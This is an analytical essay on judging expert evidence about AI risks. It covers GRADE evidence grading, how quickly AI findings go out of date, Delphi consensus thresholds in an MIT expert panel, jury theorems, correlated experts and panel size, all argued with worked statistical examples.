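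Evidence for the second claim comes from several companies, including AI developers that can see what their customers ask for. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work in a break-in. These companies are unlikely to all be wrong, but outsiders can't inspect most of the cases, and the companies choose which ones to publish, so the grade drops a level.

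The third claim matters most for policy and has the weakest support. Bengio and colleagues cite industry figures that show an 87% increase in ransomware and other destructive attacks, and a 92.7% increase in data stolen by ten ransomware families. These data are observational, so their grade starts at low. Bengio and colleagues point out that better detection could explain part of the increase, and this lowers the grade to very low. They also mark all eight of their sources on trends in data theft and attack development as industry-affiliated. Companies that sell security products have a commercial reason to report a growing threat.

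A large effect could raise the grade again, but neither figure doubled. Even a tenfold increase wouldn't raise the grade much, because the figures compare one year with the year before rather than attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't.

Bengio and colleagues reach much the same conclusion without grading the evidence. They find strong evidence that attackers use AI, but consider it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Careful prose can therefore replace a grading system, at least for people who read the whole section. Someone who reads only that there is "strong evidence" on AI and cyberattacks could easily take it to mean that AI has made attacks more widespread or severe.

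A randomised experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could ask security students to break into a test network and give half of them, chosen at random, an AI system. The evidence would start with a rating of high and probably drop one level for indirectness, because students are not criminals and a test network has no active defenders.

GRADE fits some of these questions badly. It was designed to judge the effects of treatments, while the first two claims are only about whether something happens. It is an even worse fit for forecasts. The MIT panel's 21.0% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks refers to events that haven't happened, so a GRADE reviewer would have no studies of the outcome to grade. If reviewers applied GRADE strictly, they would rate the evidence for most catastrophic AI risks very low, and the grades would not help anyone compare those risks. A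 very low grade means that the studies can't show how large a risk is, not that the risk is small.

### Evidence that is out of date within months

A review of AI risks can go out of date sooner than a review of a drug, because AI models change and the drug doesn't. The UN panel reports results from CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025. In April 2026, after they had begun using advanced AI models to look for flaws, they fixed 423.

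Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025. The UN panel's report came out five months later. A reader who relied on the earlier report would have missed the Firefox result and the newest CyberGym scores. The IPCC, by comparison, has published six main assessments in 37 years.

Some findings go out of date faster than others. If a study shows that a model can find a certain kind of flaw, later models can usually find it too, but a result showing that a model can't do something may hold only until the next release. For example, early studies of whether AI helps people with tasks similar to making biological weapons found little or no effect, but they had few participants and tested models that newer ones soon overtook. In a more recent study, a model without safeguards gave substantial help. A test that finds no way around a safeguard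 may also be obsolete as soon as someone discovers one.

A grade for AI evidence should include its date and the names of the models that researchers tested. An assessment team could also set an expiry date, after which a reassuring result no longer counts unless someone has repeated it. The UN panel plans to publish short briefs between its main reports, which should help, but readers would still need to know which older findings the briefs replace.

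### Acting before the evidence arrives

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. The UN panel describes the same problem and adds that it may be too late to intervene by the time the evidence exists.

Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. A US executive order under President Biden required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models run, instead of during training. Bengio and colleagues note that this may make training thresholds less effective.

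Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" and called its decision precautionary. If the safeguards were unnecessary, some biologists had legitimate questions refused, but the companies could loosen the filters later, whereas nobody could have undone the harm if the companies had waited and the danger was real.

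GRADE keeps the quality of evidence separate from the strength of a recommendation for a similar reason. A medical panel may strongly recommend a treatment on low-quality evidence in exceptional cases, such as when the patient would probably die without it. The panel has to explain why, so readers can see that the recommendation is strong because the stakes are high, even though the evidence is weak.

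However, the evidence dilemma is open to abuse. If weak evidence is always a reason to act, someone could use it to defend any rule, and no study could count against one. The argument is convincing for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, when the harms they address are costly and hard to reverse. Governments can decide in advance which test result would trigger expensive or permanent measures. Experts may agree on what evidence would convince them even if they disagree about whether a danger exists today.

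### The proposal that NeurIPS should build consensus

Bommasani argues that AI policy has many sources of evidence and a few good summaries of it, but no established process for turning it into scientific consensus. He proposes NeurIPS, a leading academic conference on AI that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, for this role. The paper predates the UN panel, which now does part of this work.

The proposal defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, which can include theory and simulations as well as tests. It defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. By this standard, a panel whose members all give the same rating to a risk nobody has studied has not reached scientific consensus.

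Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions that policymakers need answered. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to test their models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers haven't agreed on what those are. NeurIPS could try a permanent working group, a special track for papers that compare conflicting studies, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference.

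Bommasani expects two main objections. Some researchers will say that policy is outside the conference's scope. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already publishes work on policy and has often widened its scope. Others will say that AI researchers are too divided. Bommasani replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about a risk can often agree on how to measure it.

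The conference's ties to industry may be a bigger problem. AI companies provide much of its funding, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this with rules like those it uses for conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can leave a paper to someone else, whereas a rule on how to test AI models would affect every large developer at the conference.

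The surveys would also measure only agreement, which a debate can increase even if nobody learns anything. NeurIPS could reduce this problem by asking respondents to grade the evidence against published criteria and to name the study that most influenced their answer.

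## What does a threshold such as two thirds or 90% establish?

Most research teams that measure agreement set a threshold for consensus, such as "at least 75% of the experts give the same answer". A result above the threshold shows that this panel agreed at least that much. Whether the agreement also makes the experts' view more likely to be true depends on how reliable they are and how independently they reached that view.

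### The rules in use

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* separates two meanings of consensus, agreement with a statement and agreement among the experts. If everyone on a panel rates a danger 1 out of 5, they agree with one another perfectly, but none of them agrees that the danger is serious.

Suppose 20 experts rate a developer's responsibility for some risk from 1 to 5. One answers 2, four answer 3, eleven answer 4 and four answer 5, so the median is 4. The common rules give different verdicts on these ratings:

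| Rule | Example of a requirement | The 20 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 75% choose the same point | 55%, no consensus |
| Share above a point | 75% answer 4 or 5 | 75%, consensus |
| High median | Median of at least 4 | 4, consensus |
| Share near the median | 90% within one point of it | 95%, consensus |
| Interquartile range | At most 1 | 0.5, consensus |
| Stability | Little change since the last round | Needs two rounds |

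Some of these rules can be met even when many experts disagree. If nine of the 20 experts had answered 1 and the other eleven had answered 4, the median would still be 4. The interquartile range leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the answers, so it would be zero if four experts answered 1 and sixteen answered 4. Rowe and Wright noted that answers can be stable and still be far apart.

Experts' readiness to conform also affects some consensus rules more than others. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated a three-round Delphi study 1,000 times and scored how much each of nine consensus measures depended on the panel's features, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Readiness to conform had a large effect on seven measures, with scores of 0.2 to 0.5. It hardly affected the interquartile range (0.08), but that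 measure depended more on panel size (0.4) than any other measure did.

The same threshold can mean different things on different rating scales. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) found that 81% of 287 studies defined consensus as a percentage of experts agreeing. It also describes an experiment that compared scales of three, five and nine points, all with a 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the experimenters counted a different number of points as agreement on each scale. A result such as "75% agreed" is hard to interpret unless the study explains which answers it counted as agreement.

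### How studies choose a threshold

Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, checked a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, most often as a percentage of experts agreeing. The median threshold was 75%. In 86 studies the researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus, but they had set a threshold beforehand in only 42 of those.

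*Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of such reviews, gives a higher figure for what appears to be the same sample. It reports that 88.9% of the researchers defined consensus in advance, but that is 64 of the 72 studies with a definition, or 64% of the full 100. The overview also mentions a review in which thresholds ranged from 20% to 100%. With a threshold of 20%, a panel split evenly among five incompatible answers would reach consensus on all five.

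Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the answers can also choose whether to report consensus. In the example, 75% of the experts answered 4 or 5, which counts as consensus at a threshold of 75% but not at 80%. Both thresholds are common, so few readers would object to either.

Diamond and colleagues found that 70 of the 100 studies ended after a fixed number of rounds, and only 23 linked stopping to consensus. This is reassuring because it means most teams did not keep asking until their panel agreed.

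A panel's answers can also change because its members see how close they are to agreement, as Barrios, Guilera and colleagues found in *Consensus in the Delphi method* (2020). They ran five Delphi studies in which mental health professionals judged whether each of at least 160 items was relevant to assessing or treating people with schizophrenia. In the next round, everyone saw their own earlier answers and the percentage who had called each item relevant, then judged the items again. The 628 people who completed both rounds changed only 11% of their answers, but the share calling an item relevant usually rose if it had been at least 75% and fell if it had been lower. The odds of a rise were about 15 times as high for items at or above 75% as for those below.

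The falls were only partly the loss of consensus that Barrios and colleagues describe. If 40% of a panel call an item relevant and the share then drops to 30%, the panel has moved closer to agreement, because most members had already rejected the item. When between 50% and 75% had called an item relevant, the experts did move away from the majority view, perhaps because the organisers had asked for the shortest possible list, which made doubtful items the obvious ones to drop. All five panels saw the percentages, so the study can't show what would have happened if people had answered twice without seeing them.

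Still, the finding suggests that agreement in one round can produce more agreement in the next. An item that starts at 78% will probably end higher, and one that starts at 72% will probably end lower. Schifano and Niederberger also mention that some experts may move towards the majority to end the survey. The MIT panelists saw histograms between rounds too, so it would be useful to know how many of their ratings already met the consensus rule in September, before they had seen any histograms.

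### Two AI surveys with lower thresholds or none

Thresholds in AI research vary as much as they do in medicine. Ojanen and colleagues called agreement above 60% low consensus, above 70% medium and above 80% high. They measured agreement as the share of ratings in either the top two or the bottom two points of a five-point scale. The 20 ratings show medium consensus under this scheme. Graded labels avoid a sudden jump from "no consensus" to "consensus", but "low consensus" overstates the agreement when up to four in ten experts don't share the view.

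Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated whether each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The paper highlights three measures that more than 60% of the experts considered effective against all four risks: reporting safety incidents, assessing risks before release, and having third parties audit models before release.

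The paper gives the range of agreement across the four risks for eight priority measures:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62% | 87% |
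| Risk committees and similar structures | 59% | 79% |
| Limits that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Five of the eight measures pass 60% for all four risks, so the threshold alone doesn't explain why the paper highlights only three. Experts also included those three most often in their preferred combination of measures. With a threshold of two thirds, only incident reporting and risk assessments would pass for every risk, and third-party audits would drop out. With a threshold of 75%, none of the eight would pass.

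The agreement also applies only under the conditions stated in the question. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. An expert could agree that audits would work under these conditions and still think that the audits companies currently arrange achieve little. Only six people, or 7.9% of the sample, came from industry, so the survey provides little evidence of whether the people who would have to carry out the measures agree.

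Other pollsters don't set a threshold. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls more than 80 economists, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. The economists can agree, disagree or say they are uncertain, and the centre publishes the share who gave each answer.

In September 2026 the centre polled its economists about AI risks. Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026) explains that the concern was the size of the AI investment boom. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest about 800 billion dollars that year, and so much spending on one technology might endanger the whole economy. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* also describes the question as whether the industry is concentrating risk. The MIT panel judged weapons, misalignment and disinformation, so a reader can't combine the two panels' answers into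 one statement about what "experts" think of "AI risks".

The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports an earlier poll that shows why it helps to publish every answer. The centre asked whether AI would substantially speed up growth in income per person over ten years. Among the American economists, 4% strongly agreed, 42% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. So 46% of the panel agreed, less than a majority. But if the centre had left out the uncertain economists, agreement would have been 85%, enough to pass a threshold of 75% or 80%.

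The centre gives more weight to economists who are more confident in their answers, so these figures are not quite shares of people. The MIT panelists could answer "don't know" when rating vulnerability and responsibility, so the percentages in that study also depend on whether those answers are included in the total.

### The MIT rule in three versions

The MIT rule sounds much stricter than 60%, but Saeri and colleagues describe it in three ways:

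| Where the rule appears | Within one point of the median | On the median | The 20 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods section | At least 90% | More than 60% | No consensus |
| Supplement on design decisions | At least 90% | More than 50% | Consensus |
| Figure captions | At least 90% | No requirement | Consensus |

In the example, 19 of the 20 ratings (95%) are within one point of the median and 11 (55%) equal it. The ratings meet the rule in the supplement and in the captions, but not the one in the methods section.

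The version in the captions leaves out the requirement that a majority of the experts choose the median. If a panel splits evenly between 2, 3 and 4, the median is 3 and every rating is within one point of it. Saeri and colleagues explain in the supplement that they required a majority so that such a split wouldn't count as consensus. The captions probably just abbreviate the rule, but readers can't tell which version determined the dots and bold numbers that mark consensus in the figures. The data are public, so anyone can recount, and the answer would matter for every rating with between 50% and 60% of the experts on the median.

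All three versions use the figure of 90%, but the experts counted in it may have given different answers. If the median for an actor is 4, an expert who calls that actor "moderately responsible" and one who calls it "primarily responsible" both count towards the 90%.

The stricter versions also work poorly when the median falls between two points. If ten experts answer 4 and ten answer 5, the median is 4.5. Every answer is within one point of the median but none equals it, so the panel fails, even though these experts are closer together than the 20 in the example.

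### Why agreement clusters at the top of the scale

The MIT panel reached consensus far more often on extreme ratings. Ratings met the consensus rule in 81% of cases where an actor's median vulnerability was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but in only 14% where it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Experts may agree most about who is highly vulnerable, as Saeri and colleagues conclude, but a five-point scale would produce much of this pattern even if experts disagreed equally about every actor.

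One reason is that the median can be 5, the highest answer, only if at least half of the experts answer 5. A rating with a median of 5 therefore meets or nearly meets the supplement's requirement that a majority choose the median. The median can be 3 even if nobody answers 3, for example when ten experts answer 1 and ten answer 5, so some of the worst disagreements end up in the middle of the scale.

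The ceiling also hides differences of opinion. Suppose the experts' private views of each actor follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, so that they disagree equally about all of them. The questionnaire makes them round to a whole number, and anyone whose view is above 5 has to answer 5. The results then depend on where the average view lies:

| Average private view | On the median | Within one point | Methods section's rule |
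|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 87% | No consensus |
| 4 | 38% | 93% | No consensus |
| 5 | 69% | 93% | Consensus |

In this model, the experts reach "consensus" at the top of the scale even though they agree no more there than in the middle. Saeri and colleagues, however, call their threshold conservative and say that ratings which meet it reflect genuine agreement.

Some of the panel's agreement may well be real. Saeri and colleagues report consensus that infrastructure providers had a median vulnerability of 2 for most risks, and 2 is not at the end of the scale. In the model, an average view of 2 would put only 38% of the experts on the median. That is too few to meet the methods section's rule, so a panel that met it must have had views closer together than the model assumes. But 93% would be within one point of the median, which is enough to meet the captions' rule without any extra agreement.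 The best evidence that the agreement is real therefore depends on which rule the team applied.

A scale with finer distinctions at the top would help settle the question. Experts could, for example, estimate what share of the harm from a risk would fall on each group. Two experts who both answered "extremely vulnerable" might estimate 30% and 80%.

### When does agreement point to the truth?

Suppose that experts agree on a factual question, rather than one about duty, which may have no correct answer. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet studied whether such agreement is good evidence, using juries as his example. His theorem is still central to the argument that democracies make good decisions because many people together judge better than one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*.

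List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, sets out the assumptions of the classical model:

- The question has two possible answers, such as guilty or innocent.
- Each juror has the same probability p of being right, and p is above 50%.
- Jurors are equally good at recognising guilt and innocence.
- Once the truth is given, one juror's vote has no connection with another's.

Condorcet's theorem states that, under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time on a jury of 11 and about 98% of the time on a jury of 101.

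These percentages describe a jury before it votes. Someone reading a panel's results already knows the vote and wants to know how likely the majority is to be right, given that vote. List derives the answer from Bayes's theorem:

P = r × pᵐ / (r × pᵐ + (1 − r) × (1 − p)ᵐ)

Here r is the probability, before anyone voted, that the majority's answer was correct, and m is the margin, the number of votes for that answer minus the number against. The formula doesn't include the jury's size or the percentage in the majority. This is because a vote for and a vote against cancel out, since such a pair is equally likely whichever answer is true. Votes of 8 to 2 and 53 to 47 both leave six uncancelled votes for the majority's answer.

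If each expert is right 60% of the time and both answers were equally likely at the start, the results are:

| Vote | Share in the majority | Margin | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 3 | 67% | 3 | 77% |
| 8 to 2 | 80% | 6 | 92% |
| 53 to 47 | 53% | 6 | 92% |
| 60 to 30 | 67% | 30 | Over 99.99% |

Votes of 6 to 3 and 60 to 30 both exactly meet a two-thirds threshold, although the second is far stronger evidence. A vote of 53 to 47 fails the threshold, but it should pass and 6 to 3 should fail.

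Asking more experts can make a true claim less likely to pass an agreement threshold. If each expert is right 60% of the time, a panel of nine has a 48% chance of giving a true claim at least two thirds of its votes. A panel of 99 has only about a 10% chance, because the share of correct votes in a large panel is usually close to 60%.

List concludes that a special majority should be defined by its lead in votes rather than by a percentage, if the aim is to find the truth and the model's assumptions hold. When experts are right 60% of the time and a claim is as likely to be true as false before the vote, a lead of eight votes is enough for 95% confidence, whether the vote is 9 to 1 or 54 to 46. A surprising claim needs a bigger lead. If its probability was only 10% before the vote, a vote of 8 to 2 raises it to 56%.

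### Which side needs the supermajority?

A group may also demand a supermajority because it considers one possible mistake worse than the other. Many juries need at least 10 votes out of 12 to convict, and List explains such rules in this way. A court that considers it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one will want strong evidence of guilt.

It isn't obvious whether wrongly restricting an AI model is worse than wrongly allowing its release, so it matters which side has to reach the threshold. If a regulator acts only when 90% of experts agree that a model is dangerous, slightly more than 10% of them can prevent action. If a company may release the model only when 90% agree that it is safe, the same share can prevent the release.

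Suppose a missed danger would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Precautions are then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. With the same experts and even odds before the vote, a 45 to 40 vote that there is no danger would still leave a 12% probability of danger. A regulator could think the majority is probably right and still have good reason to take precautions.

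### When the margin is not enough

List's result depends on knowing how reliable the experts are. If they are right 60% of the time, about 60 out of 100 should give the correct answer, so a vote of 53 to 47 might lead a reader to suspect that they are not much better than a coin toss on this question. *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, by Romeijn and Atkinson, does not fix the experts' reliability in advance and instead uses the vote as evidence about it. The size of the jury then matters as well as the margin.

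Suppose a reader thinks a panel's members are right between 50% and 100% of the time and considers every rate in that range equally likely. If the reader also starts with even odds on the question, a vote of 8 to 2 means that the majority is right with a probability of 97%, while 53 to 47 gives only 72%. Most readers of an AI panel don't know how reliable its members are, because nobody has tested how often they are right about such questions. These readers have good reason to trust 8 to 2 more than 53 to 47.

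Experts may also be better at recognising danger than safety, or the other way round. List shows that the margin isn't enough in this case either. Suppose each expert says "dangerous" 90% of the time when a system is dangerous, but also 40% of the time when it is safe. If danger and safety were equally likely before the vote, a vote of 8 to 2 for "dangerous" gives a 95% probability of danger. A vote of 53 to 47 has the same margin of six, but it is overwhelming evidence that the system is safe, because a dangerous one should have received about 90 votes for "dangerous". If worried people are more likely to join panels on AI risk, as Saeri and colleagues suspect, a narrow majority for "dangerous" could be weak evidence of danger or even evidence against it.

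If experts are wrong more often than right on some question, their agreement is evidence against the majority's answer. When each has a 40% chance of being right, a vote of 8 to 2 gives the majority's answer only an 8% probability of being correct. This can happen when a common assumption in a field is false, and readers can't detect it from the vote alone.

### Experts who share sources

The least realistic assumption for AI experts is probably that their votes are independent. Many of them read the same few company reports, know the same benchmark results and follow the same colleagues. If one of those reports is wrong, many of its readers will make the same mistake.

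The 60 to 30 vote, which looked almost certain to be right, could instead be evidence for the minority's view if 40 of the 60 experts in the majority had simply adopted the conclusion of one influential report. Together, those 40 would add no more evidence than the report does. If the report were about as reliable as a single expert, the vote would be equivalent to one of 21 to 30.

Usually experts share only part of their evidence, and statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation. Let r now stand for the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The average of n independent estimates has a variance equal to one expert's variance divided by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number of experts, meaning the number of independent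 experts whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 272 experts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 272 / 28.1, or about 10. A correlation of 0.1 is weak, since one expert's errors would account for only 1% of the variation in another's. It still has a large effect because it applies to every pair of experts on the panel. The MIT panel had between 34 and 163 specialists for each risk, and their effective numbers would be:

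| Experts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 34 | 34 | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| 163 | 163 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 |

The effective number of experts can't exceed 1/r, however many join. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10, and going from 34 experts to 272 raises the effective number by less than two. A team that wants more information would do better to look for people with different evidence, including some who have never worked on AI.

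Correlation between experts also makes the percentage matter again, which it did not under List's result. With a correlation of 0.1, 90 experts count as about nine, so a vote of 60 to 30 is roughly as strong evidence as a vote of 6 to 3. The probability that the majority is right then falls from near certainty to about 77%. A large panel's margin can therefore look much more convincing than it is, though these figures are approximate because the formula for the effective number of experts describes averages of estimates, not votes.

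A higher threshold doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because a shared mistake also increases agreement. If 100 independent experts were each right 60% of the time, the chance of 90 or more choosing the correct answer would be less than one in a billion. So when 90% of a real panel agree, either its members are much more than 60% reliable on that question, or they influenced one another or relied on the same sources.

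Nobody knows the correlation for the MIT panel, and 0.1 is only an illustration. Researchers could estimate the correlation from seed questions like those in Cooke's model, by checking how often experts who get a question wrong err in the same direction. They should use the answers experts gave before receiving any feedback.

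## How many experts are enough?

Small panels can share errors just as large ones can, but their results also depend more on luck, since two or three different members could have changed the outcome. In the MIT study, this matters more for some risks than for others. Of the 272 experts, 163 claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency and 155 in governance failure, but only 48 in AI welfare and 34 in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues required at least 10 ratings per risk to consider a result stable, and every risk met this minimum.

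### Where the minimum of 10 comes from

The study's supplement explains many design decisions, but not why 10 ratings should be enough. The number seems to be customary in Delphi research. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier writers had suggested minimums of 10 to 25 participants without empirical research to justify them. Later studies cite the earlier ones. For example, *Development and validation of the IneRISE-Iman model*, a Delphi study about teaching spiritual care to nursing students, had 22 experts and cited recommendations of 10 to 30. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* recommends 8 to 23. RAND's own user manual for the method calls the available guidance "thin".

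Researchers have used panels of almost any size. *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005) mentions one study in which five experts identified dangerous drug interactions and another in which 1,142 people returned questionnaires. One team thought its panel of 37 was too small for a definite conclusion.

### What 80% agreement means at different sizes

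Suppose 80% of a panel agree that developers are highly responsible for some risk. Readers usually want to know what share of the whole expert pool would agree. If the panel is a random sample from a large pool, a Wilson interval gives the range of answers that fit the result reasonably well. For a share p among n experts, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The results for 80% agreement are:

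| Panel size | Experts who agree | 95% interval for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

When 8 of 10 experts on a panel agree, the larger pool of experts they were drawn from could be evenly split, almost unanimous, or anywhere in between. Halving the width of that range takes a panel about four times as large.

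Even a unanimous small panel leaves a lot of doubt. If all 10 experts agree, the interval for the share of the pool that agrees still starts at 72%. Raising the lower end to 90% takes 35 experts, all in agreement.

Small panels make averages unreliable too. The 84 specialists on weapons and cyberattacks put the chance of catastrophe at 21% on average, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If only 10 had answered, with the same average and spread, the margin would have been about 18 points. The true average for the pool could then have been from 3% to 39%, which seems too wide a range for the result to count as stable.

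Every MIT result comes from more than 10 experts, but environmental harm had the fewest, at 34. It was one of the five risks that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations, at 12%. Even if its experts differed only half as much as those who rated weapons, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so another panel of the same size might well have put the risk below 10%.

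All these figures are best cases because they account only for random sampling error. They leave out the effect of feedback between rounds and any bias from relying on volunteers. A larger panel recruited the same way would share any such bias.

### Passing a threshold by luck

Take the MIT study's requirement that at least 90% of ratings lie within one point of the median, and suppose that only 80% of the pool would give an answer in that range. The pool falls short of the threshold, but a panel drawn from it may still pass by luck. The opposite error happens when 95% of the pool would answer within the range but the panel happens to include too many dissenters. The chances of both errors, looking only at the 90% requirement, are:

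| Raters | Panel passes although the pool is at 80% | Panel fails although the pool is at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13% | 37% |
| 10 | 38% | 9% |
| 34 | 7% | 9% |
| 163 | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |

The chance of a false consensus nearly triples when a panel grows from 9 experts to 10, because 9 of 10 experts agreeing is exactly 90%, enough to pass a 90% threshold, whereas one dissenter among 9 leaves only 89% agreement. A minimum of 10 experts is therefore the smallest panel size that can pass with a dissenter.

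For each risk, the experts made 28 ratings, covering the vulnerability of seven actors and 14 sectors and the responsibility of the same seven actors. If agreement in the pool were 80% on each rating, a panel of 34 would have a 7% chance of wrongly declaring a consensus on any one of them, or about two of the 28 on average. A panel of 163 would almost never declare any. Some of the consensus marks for environmental harm could therefore be due to luck, but that is much less plausible for those on transparency.

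A small panel's failure to reach consensus is also weak evidence that experts disagree. With nine raters, a 90% threshold requires unanimity, and a panel drawn at random from a pool in which 95% agree would fail more than a third of the time. If a small panel finds "no consensus" on one risk and a large panel finds "consensus" on another, the difference may be due only to the sizes of the panels.

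### Thresholds that depend on panel size

For decades, medical researchers have used agreement thresholds that change with the number of experts. One example is the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which doctors judge whether a treatment suits a certain kind of patient. On a form in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues), doctors rate two heart procedures from 1 to 9 for patients with severe chest pain, with separate ratings for different patterns of blocked arteries.

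The method's usual definitions, which *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* sets out, count people instead of percentages:

| Panel size | Agreement: ratings outside the three-point region around the median | Disagreement: ratings in each extreme third of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | At most 2 | At least 3 |
| 11 to 13 | At most 3 | At least 4 |
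| 14 to 16 | At most 4 | At least 5 |

The share of doctors who must agree varies from 71% (10 of 14) to 80% (8 of 10). A result can also fall between agreement and disagreement. If seven of ten doctors answer 8 and three answer 5, too many answers are outside the region for agreement, but none are at the bottom of the scale, so the panel doesn't count as divided. Under a single 90% threshold, both this panel and one split between 1 and 9 would be reported as "no consensus".

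Another approach is to ask how many experts must agree before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed this in 1975 for choosing the questions in a test. Each expert calls a question essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If nₑ of N experts call it essential, its content validity ratio is:

(nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 0 when exactly half of the experts call the question essential and 1 when all of them do. Researchers keep the question if the ratio reaches a critical value, which depends on the size of the panel. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated exact critical values by imagining that every expert answers by tossing a coin. They looked for the smallest number of "essential" votes that coin tossers would reach at most 5% of the time:

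| Panel size | Votes needed | Share | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 15 | 12 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 20 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.30 |

By this test, a two-thirds majority is convincing on a panel of 30 but not on a panel of 10. The required share falls unevenly as panels grow. Panels of 12 and 13 both need 10 votes, so the thirteenth member lowers the share from 83% to 77%, while a fourteenth raises it to 79%. Ayre and Scally suggest that researchers consider this when choosing a panel size.

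These calculations are easy to get wrong. A colleague of Lawshe's computed the original table, but Lawshe never published the method, and both had died by the time Wilson, Pan and Schumsky tried to reconstruct it in 2012. According to Ayre and Scally, the 2012 team misread the result of a spreadsheet function and set the threshold one vote too low for every panel size. Their threshold for five experts was four votes, which a panel voting by coin toss would reach 19% of the time.

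Beating a coin toss is a low standard for experts. When 26 of 40 call a question essential, they are probably not answering at random, but 14 of them still don't think it is essential. Lawshe's approach becomes more useful for AI panels with a more demanding comparison. To show that at least 80% of the pool would answer within one point of the median, a panel needs a result that would occur at most 5% of the time if the true share were 80%:

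| Raters | Ratings needed within one point | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No result is enough | |
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 34 | 32 | 94% |
| 163 | 140 | 86% |

Ten experts can't establish that more than 80% of the wider pool agrees, even if all ten agree, because ten experts drawn at random from a pool with exactly 80% agreement would be unanimous 11% of the time. The fixed 90% threshold is too lenient for the panel on environmental harm and slightly stricter than necessary for the panel on transparency.

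### What studies of panel size have found

If the aim is to combine numerical estimates rather than measure agreement, a handful of experts may provide most of the benefit of a larger panel. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, averaged probability distributions from people in training exercises. The calibration of the averages improved rapidly as the number of people rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that.

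The improvement came from correcting overconfidence. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, and averaging several distributions with different centres produces a wider one. Hora also proved that averaging the distributions of well-calibrated experts can only make calibration worse. Since most experts in Cooke's studies were overconfident, an average will usually help. But Hora's result is about uncertain quantities, and it doesn't show that six people can reveal what a profession thinks.

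Shared errors also cause diminishing returns from adding experts, because they reduce the effective number of experts. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modelled sources with dependent errors and found that the upper limits on their combined precision are often "remarkably low".

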